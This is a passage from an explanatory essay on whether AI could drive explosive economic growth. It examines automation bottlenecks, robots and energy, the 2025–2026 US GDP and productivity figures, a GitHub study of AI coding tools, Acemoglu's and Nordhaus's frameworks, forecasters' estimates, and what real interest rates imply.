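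Growth depends heavily on how quickly machines take over tasks. Suppose machines already do half of all tasks at no cost and the elasticity is 0.5. Output rises sixteenfold by the time they do 31 out of every 32 tasks, even if the displaced workers stay idle. The table shows how long that takes.

| Share of the remaining tasks that machines take over each year | Time needed | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|
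| 2% (roughly the rate since 1950) | 137 years | 2% a year |
| 4% (roughly the rate in computer manufacturing) | 68 years | 4% a year |
| 9% | 29 years | 10% a year |
| 75% | 2 years | fourfold every year |

The last row comes from Windows on Theory, which assumes that the number of tasks AI can't do halves every six months, matching the pace of METR's time horizons. It calls this assumption extremely aggressive because firms may be slow to use what AI can do. The assumption would also mean automating tasks about 18 times as fast as computer manufacturers did, and they were the fastest of the industries Jones and Tonetti studied. But for growth of 10 percent a year, the whole economy would need to automate tasks only about twice as fast as computer manufacturers did.

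Davidson and colleagues also answer the objection by pointing to the speed of automation. The tasks not yet automated get scarcer relative to everything else, but their number also shrinks, and the outcome depends on which happens faster. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to economists' belief that weak links seriously constrain growth. But an optimist can accept that belief and still expect machines to remove the weak links within a few years. No statistical agency records the share of tasks that machines take over each year.

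### Physical work and robots

Physical work is the most obvious candidate for a lasting weak link. About 30 percent of American workers need to use their feet or legs at work, and AI tools are less used and less useful in jobs such as moving freight or preparing food.

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), the neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu model an economy in which an intelligence sector works out what to do and a physical sector does it. Each sector uses both people and its own kind of capital. A restaurant, for instance, needs a recipe and a cook. Better recipes help, but no recipe lets one cook serve a whole city. If AI grows without limit while the physical sector stays the same size, each increase in intelligence adds less to output, which approaches a ceiling.

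The height of that ceiling depends on how well intelligence can replace physical inputs. Kording and Marinescu set this elasticity of substitution at 0.6. If intelligence also earned 60 percent of all income, the formula for free tasks would put the ceiling at about four times today's output. With an elasticity of 0.3 it would be one and a half times, and with an elasticity of 1 or more there would be no ceiling. They acknowledge that no direct measurement of the elasticity exists. They use the one between capital and labour in American factories, because they think capital resembles the physical input and labour the intelligent one.

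Supporters of this objection also cite evidence that intelligence has limited returns among people. A study of gifted children turned away two future Nobel prize winners because their test scores were too low, and among the top 3 percent of earners, cognitive ability falls slightly as pay rises. This is weak evidence about AI, because differences between people are small compared with the difference between one researcher and a million tireless ones. Luck also plays a large part in who gets very rich.

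A more serious gap is that the ceiling applies only to a given set of physical equipment. AI can't run a machine past its limits, but if it helps to invent cheaper and more capable machines, the ceiling rises. How long the ceiling holds back growth then depends on how quickly equipment improves, and so far it has improved slowly. According to Kording and Marinescu, the average industrial robot cost more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025, adjusted for inflation. The price has halved about every 13 years, and the decline is slowing. By comparison, the price of having AI write a given text has been halving about every six months.

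A robot's price is a poor guide to how many jobs it can do, however. Bayesian Investor argues that software is no longer the main obstacle. On this view, robots can now learn roughly as well as people, and the remaining work is ordinary hardware engineering plus a lot of data and computing power. Bayesian Investor therefore expects robots to match a typical worker by around the end of the decade, while Jones and Tonetti's slow version implies that this will happen in the 2040s or later. Windows on Theory sees no fundamental reason why robots' abilities should improve much more slowly than those of other AI systems, but knows of no data on the point.

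Manufacturers would still have to build the robots. If they doubled production every year, an exceptional pace for heavy equipment, production would take ten years to grow a thousandfold. A robot that could do most physical jobs in 2030 would therefore affect national output mainly in the later 2030s. This timeline is slower than the six-year singularity but much faster than Jones and Tonetti's slow path.

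### Energy, experiments and rules

Robots and data centres need energy, and Conversable Economist adds that AI can't create more land or natural resources. Bayesian Investor expects energy to limit growth after 2030. The small share of today's income that goes to owners of natural resources understates their importance, because in an economy of weak links that share would rise as everything else got cheaper. Computers have become about a hundred times more energy-efficient per decade, but melting steel can't improve nearly that fast, because physics sets a minimum on the energy it takes. This objection lacks an estimate of how fast energy supply could grow if firms were willing to pay far more for it.

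The objection has better evidence when the slow task is an experiment, since clinical trials already take far longer than designing a drug. Such delays mostly slow new ideas in medicine and other fields that depend on long tests. They would matter less for growth if most new ideas came from fields with quick experiments, such as software.

Regulation is harder to assess because governments can change it. Jones uses self-driving cars as an example of slow change. They completed a desert race in 2005, but more than 20 years later most people still drive themselves. Rules explain only part of that delay, since the technology also took much longer than its developers expected. A government that saw a rival country growing at 10 percent a year might relax its rules quickly, or voters alarmed by the disruption might demand stricter ones, and neither response has a close historical precedent.

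Weak links also exist within a single job. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones points out that there are more radiologists now than there were then, and that they earn more. Radiologists do much besides reading scans, and faster reading makes the rest of their work more valuable. Automating part of a job can therefore raise demand for the people who do it, but this example doesn't show how long that lasts once AI can do the other parts too.

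### Human work and growth that follows computing power

Some tasks might stay with people simply because customers want a person. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since 1997, but fans still follow human champions. Jones and Tonetti mention professional sport, kindergarten teaching and caring for a confused dementia patient overnight among the tasks likely to stay human for decades. The evidence that customers will keep insisting on people is mostly examples and intuition, because customers have rarely been able to choose a machine of equal quality.

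In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, argues that many such tasks would not limit growth even if people kept doing them. He separates "bottleneck" work, which must keep increasing for output to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which can stay fixed without becoming ever more valuable. Producing energy, growing food and advancing science are probably bottlenecks, while the arts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics are probably supplementary.

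Restrepo then assumes that AI eventually learns to do every kind of work with some finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing keeps growing without limit. If only people did some bottleneck task, its value would climb as computing power grew, because everything else would multiply while this task stayed fixed. Sooner or later it would be worth using even an enormous amount of computing to do it. So machines end up doing all bottleneck work, and from then on output grows at the same rate as computing power. People still earn wages, but their share of total income shrinks towards zero.

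On this argument, weak links delay fast growth but can't prevent it. Output need not grow as fast as the computing power of new AI chips, which rises 2.5-fold a year. For physical work, Restrepo counts both energy and computing as resources that have to grow, and power supplies expand far more slowly than chip performance. He also finds no singularity, even when AI does the science, but his model takes the growth of computing as given. Growth could accelerate if a richer economy bought more chips, the loop that Davidson and colleagues study.

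No one has measured how much computing the hardest essential task in Restrepo's argument requires. His result holds for any finite amount, but the amount determines whether machines take over in 2035 or 2135. In their reply, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, cite an analysis of jobs that computer vision could already do. In many of these jobs, people would remain cheaper than machines for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. They add that ordinary microprocessors improved by 52 percent a year from 1994 to 2003 but by only 4 percent a year from 2015 to 2018. Graphics chips, on which most AI runs, have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits.

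Thompson and colleagues also doubt that computing can replace scarce materials such as rare earth minerals, and this scarcity would limit growth even if AI replaced every worker. But they strengthen Restrepo's case about human work. Output can grow without limit even if AI never does everything a person can, as long as customers accept an imperfect substitute.

### Richer people may work less

Vollrath points out that people work less as they get richer, which Jones calls a good thing. This applies to very fast growth too. If hours fell by 0.2 percent whenever output per hour rose by 1 percent, the drop in hours would reduce output growth by about a fifth but wouldn't cap it.

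Cutting working hours would reduce output most in the world that Jones and Tonetti describe, where human labour is the scarce input and output would fall nearly in proportion. Those hours would also be very well paid, which would tempt some people to work more and let others afford to stop. Nobody has measured how people would choose at several times today's income. The choice would matter far less in Restrepo's economy, where machines produce nearly everything and GDP would hardly change if everyone retired.

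## Adoption, productivity statistics and what forecasters expect

Premise 4 of the growth argument is that AI raises output enough to show up against a 2 percent trend. So far it hasn't. American GDP grew very quickly in the third quarter of 2026, but growth over the latest four quarters was about 2.2 percent, much the same as in the 2010s. Optimists reply that the official figures miss part of what AI does, and that earlier technologies took years to show up in those figures.

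### The official figures for 2026

GDP rose at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, after 2.2 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted a whole year, so output rose by about 1.1 percent in three months. The Bureau's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts the annual rate at 2.1 percent for the first quarter, and Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, gives only 0.2 percent for the last quarter of 2025. The third quarter therefore accounts for about half of the growth over these four quarters.

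Early estimates are also unreliable. Statisticians first put third-quarter growth at 3.4 percent, then less than a month later raised it by 0.9 points to 4.3 percent. They also raised their second-quarter figure from 1.5 to 2.2 percent. Many forecasters expect AI to add a tenth or two of a percentage point to annual growth, far less than these revisions.

Output per hour shows a similar pattern. It rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter, as Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports from the official release of 5 November. In manufacturing it rose by only 0.3 percent. Over the year to the third quarter, output per hour rose 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The 3.6 percent figure predates the upward revision to GDP, so a later estimate may well be higher.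 But raising one quarter's annual rate by one point adds only a quarter of a point to growth over the year.

A productivity gain of 2.1 percent is above the 1.4 percent a year of the past decade and well below the 3.1 percent a year between 1995 and 2004, but it is too early to call it a new trend. If growth in a single year typically differs from its long-run average by about one percentage point, an average over several years has a typical error of one point divided by the square root of the number of years. Economists would then need about eight years of data to be reasonably sure that the average had risen from 1.4 to 2.1 percent. A rise to 3.1 percent would be clear within two years. If a revival as large as the one in the 1990s has begun, it should soon be visible, but a smaller improvement could remain unconfirmed into the 2030s.

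The timing also makes it hard to credit AI for the productivity growth. Output per hour has grown consistently since the pandemic (Marketplace, *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy*, 2026), and that growth began before most firms had used generative AI.

### Growth from building data centres

AI can raise GDP through investment and through use, and the two have very different implications for the boom loop. When a company builds a data centre, the national accounts record the spending as investment, so GDP rises even if nobody uses the computers. Using AI raises GDP only if firms produce more, or if they produce the same amount with fewer people and the displaced workers find other useful work.

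Much of the growth in 2026 came from business investment. In the first estimate for the third quarter, this investment rose at an annual rate of 12.7 percent, with computers and related equipment up 37.4 percent and software up 9.6 percent (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). GDP was later revised, partly because investment was even higher than first estimated.

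These figures overstate the contribution to GDP because the United States imports so many of the chips. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians add up all spending and then subtract imports. If a company spends $100 million on imported processors, investment and imports both rise by $100 million, and GDP doesn't change. Rainey (2026) points out in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that chip imports held back growth in the third quarter, and that data centres displaced home building, which fell by 3.3 percent. A measure of only consumer spending and private investment, which counts imported goods as well as domestic ones, rose by 5.8 percent.

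Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) try to separate these effects in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* by adding up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment, then subtracting estimated imports. They find that AI-related spending contributed meaningfully to growth from the start of 2025 to early 2026, but that imports offset much of the contribution in some quarters. Their note came out on 17 July and is probably the "new Fed paper" that Pethokoukis discussed five days later in his post on the Acela Corridor and San Francisco. For the last quarter of 2025, Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2 percent growth over the year, or a little over 0.4 percentage points.

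Investment also has to keep rising to keep adding to growth. On Wachter and Wachter's figures, the five largest investors will increase their spending from 2.4 percent of GDP in 2026 to 3.4 percent in 2027. If half of the increase went to imports, this would add about half a percentage point to growth in 2027. If spending then stayed at 3.4 percent of GDP, it would add almost nothing to growth in 2028, and if it fell back to 2.4 percent, it would subtract half a point. A building boom can therefore lift growth for several years without changing the long-run trend, unless the data centres make the rest of the economy more productive.

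Soto and colleagues look for that second effect by comparing industries. If using AI were making firms more productive, output per hour should grow faster in industries where AI can do more of the work, such as finance, information and professional services, than in industries with less use for it, such as construction and hospitality. It has grown faster there, but it did so before generative AI as well, and the gap had not clearly widened by mid-2026. Soto and colleagues conclude that the evidence fits a building phase. A widening gap would be better evidence for the boom loop than one quarter of strong GDP growth, but it would not be proof, because these industries have long differed for other reasons.

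### From a capable model to a more productive firm

The usual explanation for the delay is the productivity J-curve, which Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described in 2021. A firm that adopts a major new technology has to redesign its procedures, retrain its staff and reorganise its data. This work is an investment, but statisticians mostly don't count it as one, because the firm neither buys nor sells it.

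A hypothetical firm has 100 people who produce 100 units a year. In the first year, it assigns five of them to redesign the work around AI. The other 95 produce 95 units, so measured productivity falls by 5 percent, although everyone is working as hard as before. In the third year, the redesign is finished and all 100 people produce 110 units. Measured productivity has risen almost 16 percent from its low point, but the firm is only 10 percent more productive than at the start. The official figures first understate progress and then overstate it, and a graph of them looks like a letter J.

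The J-curve could explain weak productivity growth in the early years of AI, but its supporters can read both low growth and high growth as evidence for it, the first as the investment phase and the second as the harvest phase. One way to test it is to compare firms. If it is right, the firms that reorganised first should be the first to pull ahead, after a dip in productivity that firms using AI only casually did not have. Part of any rapid growth in the harvest phase would only make up for the earlier dip, which is a reason for optimists to be cautious about it.

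Soto and colleagues stress that METR's time horizons measure only what is technically feasible. A capable model must also be cheap enough to use, among other conditions, before it raises a firm's output. That depends on the price of computing and on the large fixed cost of connecting the model to the firm's own systems. Chips now do much more work per dollar, but fast memory has become a bottleneck, and two Korean companies make about 70 percent of the world's supply of the standard kind.

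Firms then have to use the model for a substantial share of their work. The Census Bureau asks firms every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. A rising share say yes, and large firms are generally ahead. The survey doesn't record how much firms use AI, so a company where one person drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has automated its accounts department. Other surveys suggest that most use remains shallow.

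The process usually has to change as well. Daly gives the example of banks that use AI to review the documents in a loan application and check the final version. This saves time, but the loan still goes through the same sequence of departments and approvals. She compares this to replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor and leaving the machines where they were.

### Code written and software released

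Programmers adopted AI earlier and more heavily than almost anyone else, and they leave detailed records of their work. This makes them a good group for studying how much of a productivity gain at one step reaches the final product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks more than 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026 on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It combines the public records with Microsoft's internal data on who used which AI tools.

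Demirer and colleagues compared three kinds of tool. Autocomplete suggests the next lines as a programmer types. "Sync" agents write and edit code while the programmer works alongside them, and "async" agents take a task and work on it alone. The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had access to such tools. The two had to have been about equally active over the previous 12 weeks. This matters because people often adopt a new tool just as they start a busy project, and work they would have done anyway could then be mistaken for an effect of the tool.

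The table shows how much developers produced after adopting all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of what they would otherwise have produced. A commit is a saved set of changes, a pull request is a request for colleagues to review and accept changes, and a release is a version ready for users.

| Output | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
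| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers wrote 17 times as much code and released 30 percent more software. With each tool, the amount of code grew much more than the number of releases. Autocomplete alone increased lines of code by 228 percent, commits by 36 percent and releases by 10 percent. Sync agents added 741 percent to lines of code but only 20 percent to releases.

MIT Sloan notes that Demirer and colleagues did not calculate an effect on releases for async agents, so the 30 percent increase in the last row of the table comes from the other two kinds of tool. Commits produced with those two rose to 2.4 times their previous level, while releases rose to 1.3 times theirs, so the gap is still large on a fair comparison.

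Demirer and colleagues attribute it to the steps that people still do, such as reviewing changes and deciding when a product is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next. Their estimate is slightly below the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assumed for the whole economy, and it is based on observing AI at work rather than on past changes in wages and prices. At an elasticity of 0.25, if the work that makes up half of a product's cost became free, output would rise by only about 26 percent, assuming the freed workers stay idle.

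The gain shrank further once the software reached the public. New applications have become more common since mid-2025 in Apple's and Google's app stores and among extensions for the Chrome browser, though hardly at all on SourceForge, an older download site. Total use of new applications in their first three months did not increase in any of the four, and a larger share of them attracted almost no users. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional applications are poor or people need time to discover them.

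The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which is where an AI laboratory or a bank would benefit most. It also counts releases without measuring their contents, so it would miss any increase in features per release. Still, the result is a strong reason to distrust estimates of AI's effect that are based on the amount of code.

### The dispute over 2025

The best-known claim that AI had already raised national productivity came from Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab. In February 2026 he estimated that American productivity had grown by about 2.7 percent in 2025, almost twice its average of 1.4 percent over the previous decade. He thought the economy was leaving the investment phase of the J-curve and entering a "harvest phase" (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). He added that several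 more periods of sustained growth would be needed to confirm a trend.

Brynjolfsson relied on the government's cut to its estimate of jobs added in 2025, from 584,000 to 181,000, and on forecasters' running estimates that GDP was growing at 3.7 percent in the fourth quarter. Producing more with fewer workers than previously estimated means higher productivity.

Both numbers support less than they seem to. The revision removed about 400,000 of roughly 160 million jobs, which raises output per worker by 0.25 percent. The GDP figure was much too high. The current estimate for that quarter is 0.2 percent, and this correction lowers output at the end of 2025 by almost 0.9 percent and average output for the year by about 0.2 percent. Brynjolfsson's 2.7 percent then falls to between 1.8 and 2.5 percent, depending on how he measured the year's growth, and that range includes the official estimate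 of 2.1 percent.

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, took the opposite view in the same week. "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data," he wrote, adapting the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark about computers. *AI is everywhere except in the data* (Ma, 2026) reports that Slok saw no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins of large companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. He allowed that a J-curve might explain this, but added, "Maybe not." Economists at Goldman Sachs also saw little or no effect of AI on growth in 2025.

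The official breakdown of productivity growth in 2025 favours Slok's view. Gains from using AI well should appear mainly in TFP, which grew by only 0.8 percent that year, slightly below its average since 2019. Brynjolfsson's own group, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, has not found a break either. On 1 July 2026, its *Tracking the economic singularity* rated the evidence from both labour productivity and TFP as neutral.

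Some evidence does support his view. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, a forecasting firm, observed that output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment there fell. He took this to mean that AI was contributing substantially to productivity. But these industries sell AI and the equipment for it, so a spending boom would raise their output even if their customers gained nothing. Brown also thought the earlier job cuts were probably a correction for overhiring during the pandemic.

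The official figures could also be missing some productivity gains. Statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, so if AI makes legal advice cheaper and they don't fully adjust for the lower price, the national accounts can show a law firm producing less when it is advising more clients. Statisticians may also credit new equipment with gains that came from better methods. Early figures have missed a productivity boom before. Daly recalls that the data released in 1995 and 1996 did not show faster growth, although later revisions showed that it had begun before 1995. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, rightly distrusted the official numbers because they didn't fit what companies were telling him and what they were spending on computers. Making the same argument now would require similar evidence from companies, but Daly finds that even firms that call AI useful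 report few transformative gains.

### Acemoglu's estimate and newer inputs

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated that AI would raise TFP by only about 0.7 percent *in total* over ten years. Sceptics have quoted this figure ever since. His method uses a standard result in economics, that when some tasks become slightly cheaper, TFP rises by those tasks' share of total costs multiplied by the saving. He therefore multiplied three numbers:

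TFP gain = share of tasks AI can affect × share of those worth automating × average cost saving

He put the first at about 20 percent and the second at 23 percent. Early experiments with AI tools suggested savings of about 27 percent of labour costs, and labour is a little over half of all costs, so the third number is about 15 percent. The product is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.15, or about 0.7 percent.

All three numbers predate AI agents that can do long tasks by themselves. The 23 percent came from a computer vision study of how many visual inspection tasks a machine could do more cheaply than a person. It gives little evidence about whether it pays to have a language model write a report.

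Acemoglu assumed a cost saving of 27 percent, which looks reasonable in light of newer evidence, even for much better tools. A developer who makes 2.8 times as many commits needs 64 percent less time for each, but a developer who produces 1.3 times as many releases needs only 23 percent less time for each. Releases are the more relevant measure because the finished product is what matters to the economy.

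The other two numbers have probably risen a lot. Suppose AI can now affect 40 percent of tasks and half of those are worth automating. With the saving per release, TFP would rise by about 2.5 percent over ten years, adding a quarter of a point to annual growth. With the saving per commit, it would rise by about 7 percent, adding about 0.7 points a year, or half the size of the 1995 to 2004 revival. These inputs are only illustrative, but they show that one can accept Acemoglu's method and still expect several times his result.

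Acemoglu now seems to expect a wider impact on work. In July 2026 he told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, that AI would probably displace 10 percent of jobs within a decade. In his 2024 calculation, AI took over less than 5 percent of tasks. Putting 10 percent into the formula and leaving the cost saving unchanged gives a TFP gain of 1.5 percent, which is twice his earlier estimate but still small. AI could therefore put many people out of work without raising output much, if it does their jobs only slightly more cheaply than they did.

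The method can't settle whether a boom loop is possible, because it assumes that AI neither improves itself nor speeds up invention. It calculates how much cheaper AI makes the tasks that people already do, and is accurate only for fairly small changes. His estimate is best read as a forecast of what happens if premises 2 and 3 are false.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, proposed in 2021 to look for signs of explosive growth directly. He asked what the statistics would show if the economy were approaching an "economic singularity", in which rapid progress in computing spreads through the economy and makes growth accelerate. He suggested six tests:

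- Capital replaces labour easily.
- Productivity growth rises.
- A growing share of income goes to the owners of capital.
- The capital stock grows faster than output, and at an increasing pace.
- Computers and software make up a growing share of capital.
- More productivity growth escapes the official accounts.

Nordhaus concluded at the time that the singularity was not near. Brynjolfsson's group now updates the results of his tests every month. The group keeps the tests of productivity, capital's share of income, and the share of computers and software. It drops his first and last tests because nobody regularly measures what they require. It also drops the fourth because theory doesn't say which way it should go, since output could grow faster than the stock of machines if machines became productive enough. The group has added several other measures and was following twelve in July 2026.

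| Evidence for explosive growth | Measures |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software's share of software and research assets; growth in electricity generation |
| None either way | Growth in output, TFP, output per hour and energy use; capital's share of the cost of electronics; the highest such share in any industry |

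The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present", although six of the twelve measures point towards explosive growth and none point away from it. Its caution seems justified because the scoring makes positive results easy to get. For each measure, the group estimates the trend up to 2019, then checks whether recent values are high compared with those expected if the measure had stayed flat since 2010. Any measure that was already rising before 2019 and kept rising will eventually score as strong evidence. The group describes both measures rated as strong evidence as continuing their earlier upward trends, so these ratings don't show that anything changed when AI arrived.

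About two of the twelve measures would count as at least mild evidence by chance, even if nothing had happened, because a measure qualifies if it lands in the top fifth of the expected range.

The measures most relevant to the loop show no movement. Following growth models in which machines build machines, the group traces each dollar spent on electronics through the manufacturer, its suppliers and their suppliers to its final recipients. If all of it went to owners of capital, the industry would be reproducing itself without human labour. Capital's share of income has risen across the economy as a whole, but in electronics, which makes the machines the loop needs, it is flat or falling slightly. In the industry where capital's share is highest, it is still below its level earlier this century.

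### What forecasters expect

Official and academic forecasters mostly expect a small effect. Slok cites the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, and the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares economic forecasts for Congress. The table lists their estimates alongside others on roughly the same scale.

| Forecast | What AI adds to annual growth |
|---|---|
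| Acemoglu, 2024 | Less than 0.1 points (TFP), over ten years |
| Congressional Budget Office | 0.1 points (TFP), to 2036 |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 0.1 to 0.2 points (TFP), to 2035 |
| Wachter and Wachter, lowest scenario | A little over 1 point (GDP), to 2030 |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | 3 to 8 points (GDP), if growth reaches 5 to 10 percent |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of at least 30, far more than ordinary disagreement about the economy could produce. The forecasters are making predictions about different technologies. The Congressional Budget Office refers explicitly to the spread of generative AI applications "currently in production", so it takes the technology more or less as it is and estimates how many firms will adopt it. Amodei is talking about systems that his company hopes to build. The Office could be right if AI stops improving, and Amodei could be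 right if it continues to improve. The Office did not consider a boom loop, so its low forecast is not evidence against one.

Wachter and Wachter's lowest scenario is harder to reconcile with the official forecasts because it involves no further breakthroughs. It assumes only that companies will earn the profits needed to justify what they are already spending. If the Congressional Budget Office is right instead, much of that spending will lose money.

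Opinion among economists may be shifting. In July 2026, hundreds of prominent economists signed a joint statement on AI's opportunities and risks (Axios, 2026). Guggenheim describes it as a call for action on the social and economic disruption AI may cause. Economists can worry about disruption without expecting fast growth, so the statement doesn't show that the signatories have raised their growth forecasts. The Federal Reserve has also set up a task force on productivity and jobs. Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment* describes it as a way to help the Fed's policymakers understand the effects of AI.

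### The interest-rate test

Investors have money at stake, so their expectations could be more informative than surveys or official forecasts. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that imminent explosive growth should raise real (after-inflation) interest rates. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now, and some would rather borrow, so it takes a higher return to persuade people to save. If machines become very productive, firms will also pay higher interest to borrow the money to buy them.

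Economists often summarise the first part of the argument as

real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth of consumption

where γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, each additional percentage point of expected growth raises the real rate by one point. Growth of 30 percent a year would then go with real interest rates of at least 30 percent, and nobody has seen anything like that in a modern rich economy. The test has an advantage over productivity figures because rates should rise when investors start to *expect* explosive growth, years before it happens.

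The usual measure is the yield on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rates this yield as mild evidence of faster growth, because it is higher than its pre-2020 history would suggest but not decisively outside the normal range. So bond investors are not confident that growth will explode within the next decade.

The test is much less informative about whether they think it *possible*. Suppose investors expect consumption to grow at 2 percent a year for five years. For the next five, they see some chance of 30 percent annual growth and otherwise expect 2 percent. With γ at 1, the ten-year yield would rise as follows.

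| Chance of explosive growth | Rise in the ten-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 points |
| 25% | 2 points |
| 50% | 4.5 points |
| 100% | 13 points |

A 10 percent chance of a boom raises the yield on safe bonds by much less than a tenth of what a certain boom would, because a safe bond is most useful to its owner if the boom doesn't come. Bond owners will be rich in a boom anyway, but they will need the money without one, so they remain willing to hold bonds at modest yields. Wachter and Wachter get a similar result from their model. With expected long-run growth of about 7 percent a year, the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, while the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of bonds rises by about 3 points.

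Real yields can easily move by half a percentage point or more for reasons unrelated to explosive growth. Consumer prices rose by 3.8 percent in the year to October 2026, and Brown thinks the strong GDP figures could give the Federal Reserve more room to raise interest rates. Inflation-protected bonds compensate their owners for higher prices, but their yields still rise when investors expect the Fed to raise rates. Heavy government borrowing also pushes yields up, as does data centre construction, because technology companies compete with other borrowers for savings. A rise in yields could therefore reflect the building boom alone.

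Yields could also stay low while investors became more worried about AI. The equation depends on how much bond buyers expect their own spending to grow. Savers who expected AI to enrich its owners and take away ordinary jobs would save more, which would push yields down. But a fear that AI might kill everyone would raise yields, because there would be less point in saving.

Investors may be mistaken, and those who know better can't easily correct bond prices. Someone convinced that growth will explode in 2033 could bet now that prices will fall, but would have to pay to maintain that bet every year until other investors agreed. Winning it would also bring little benefit if everyone was about to become rich. Bond yields are therefore good evidence that investors don't consider explosive growth by the early 2030s likely, but they don't show whether investors give it a one in ten chance or have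 never thought about it.
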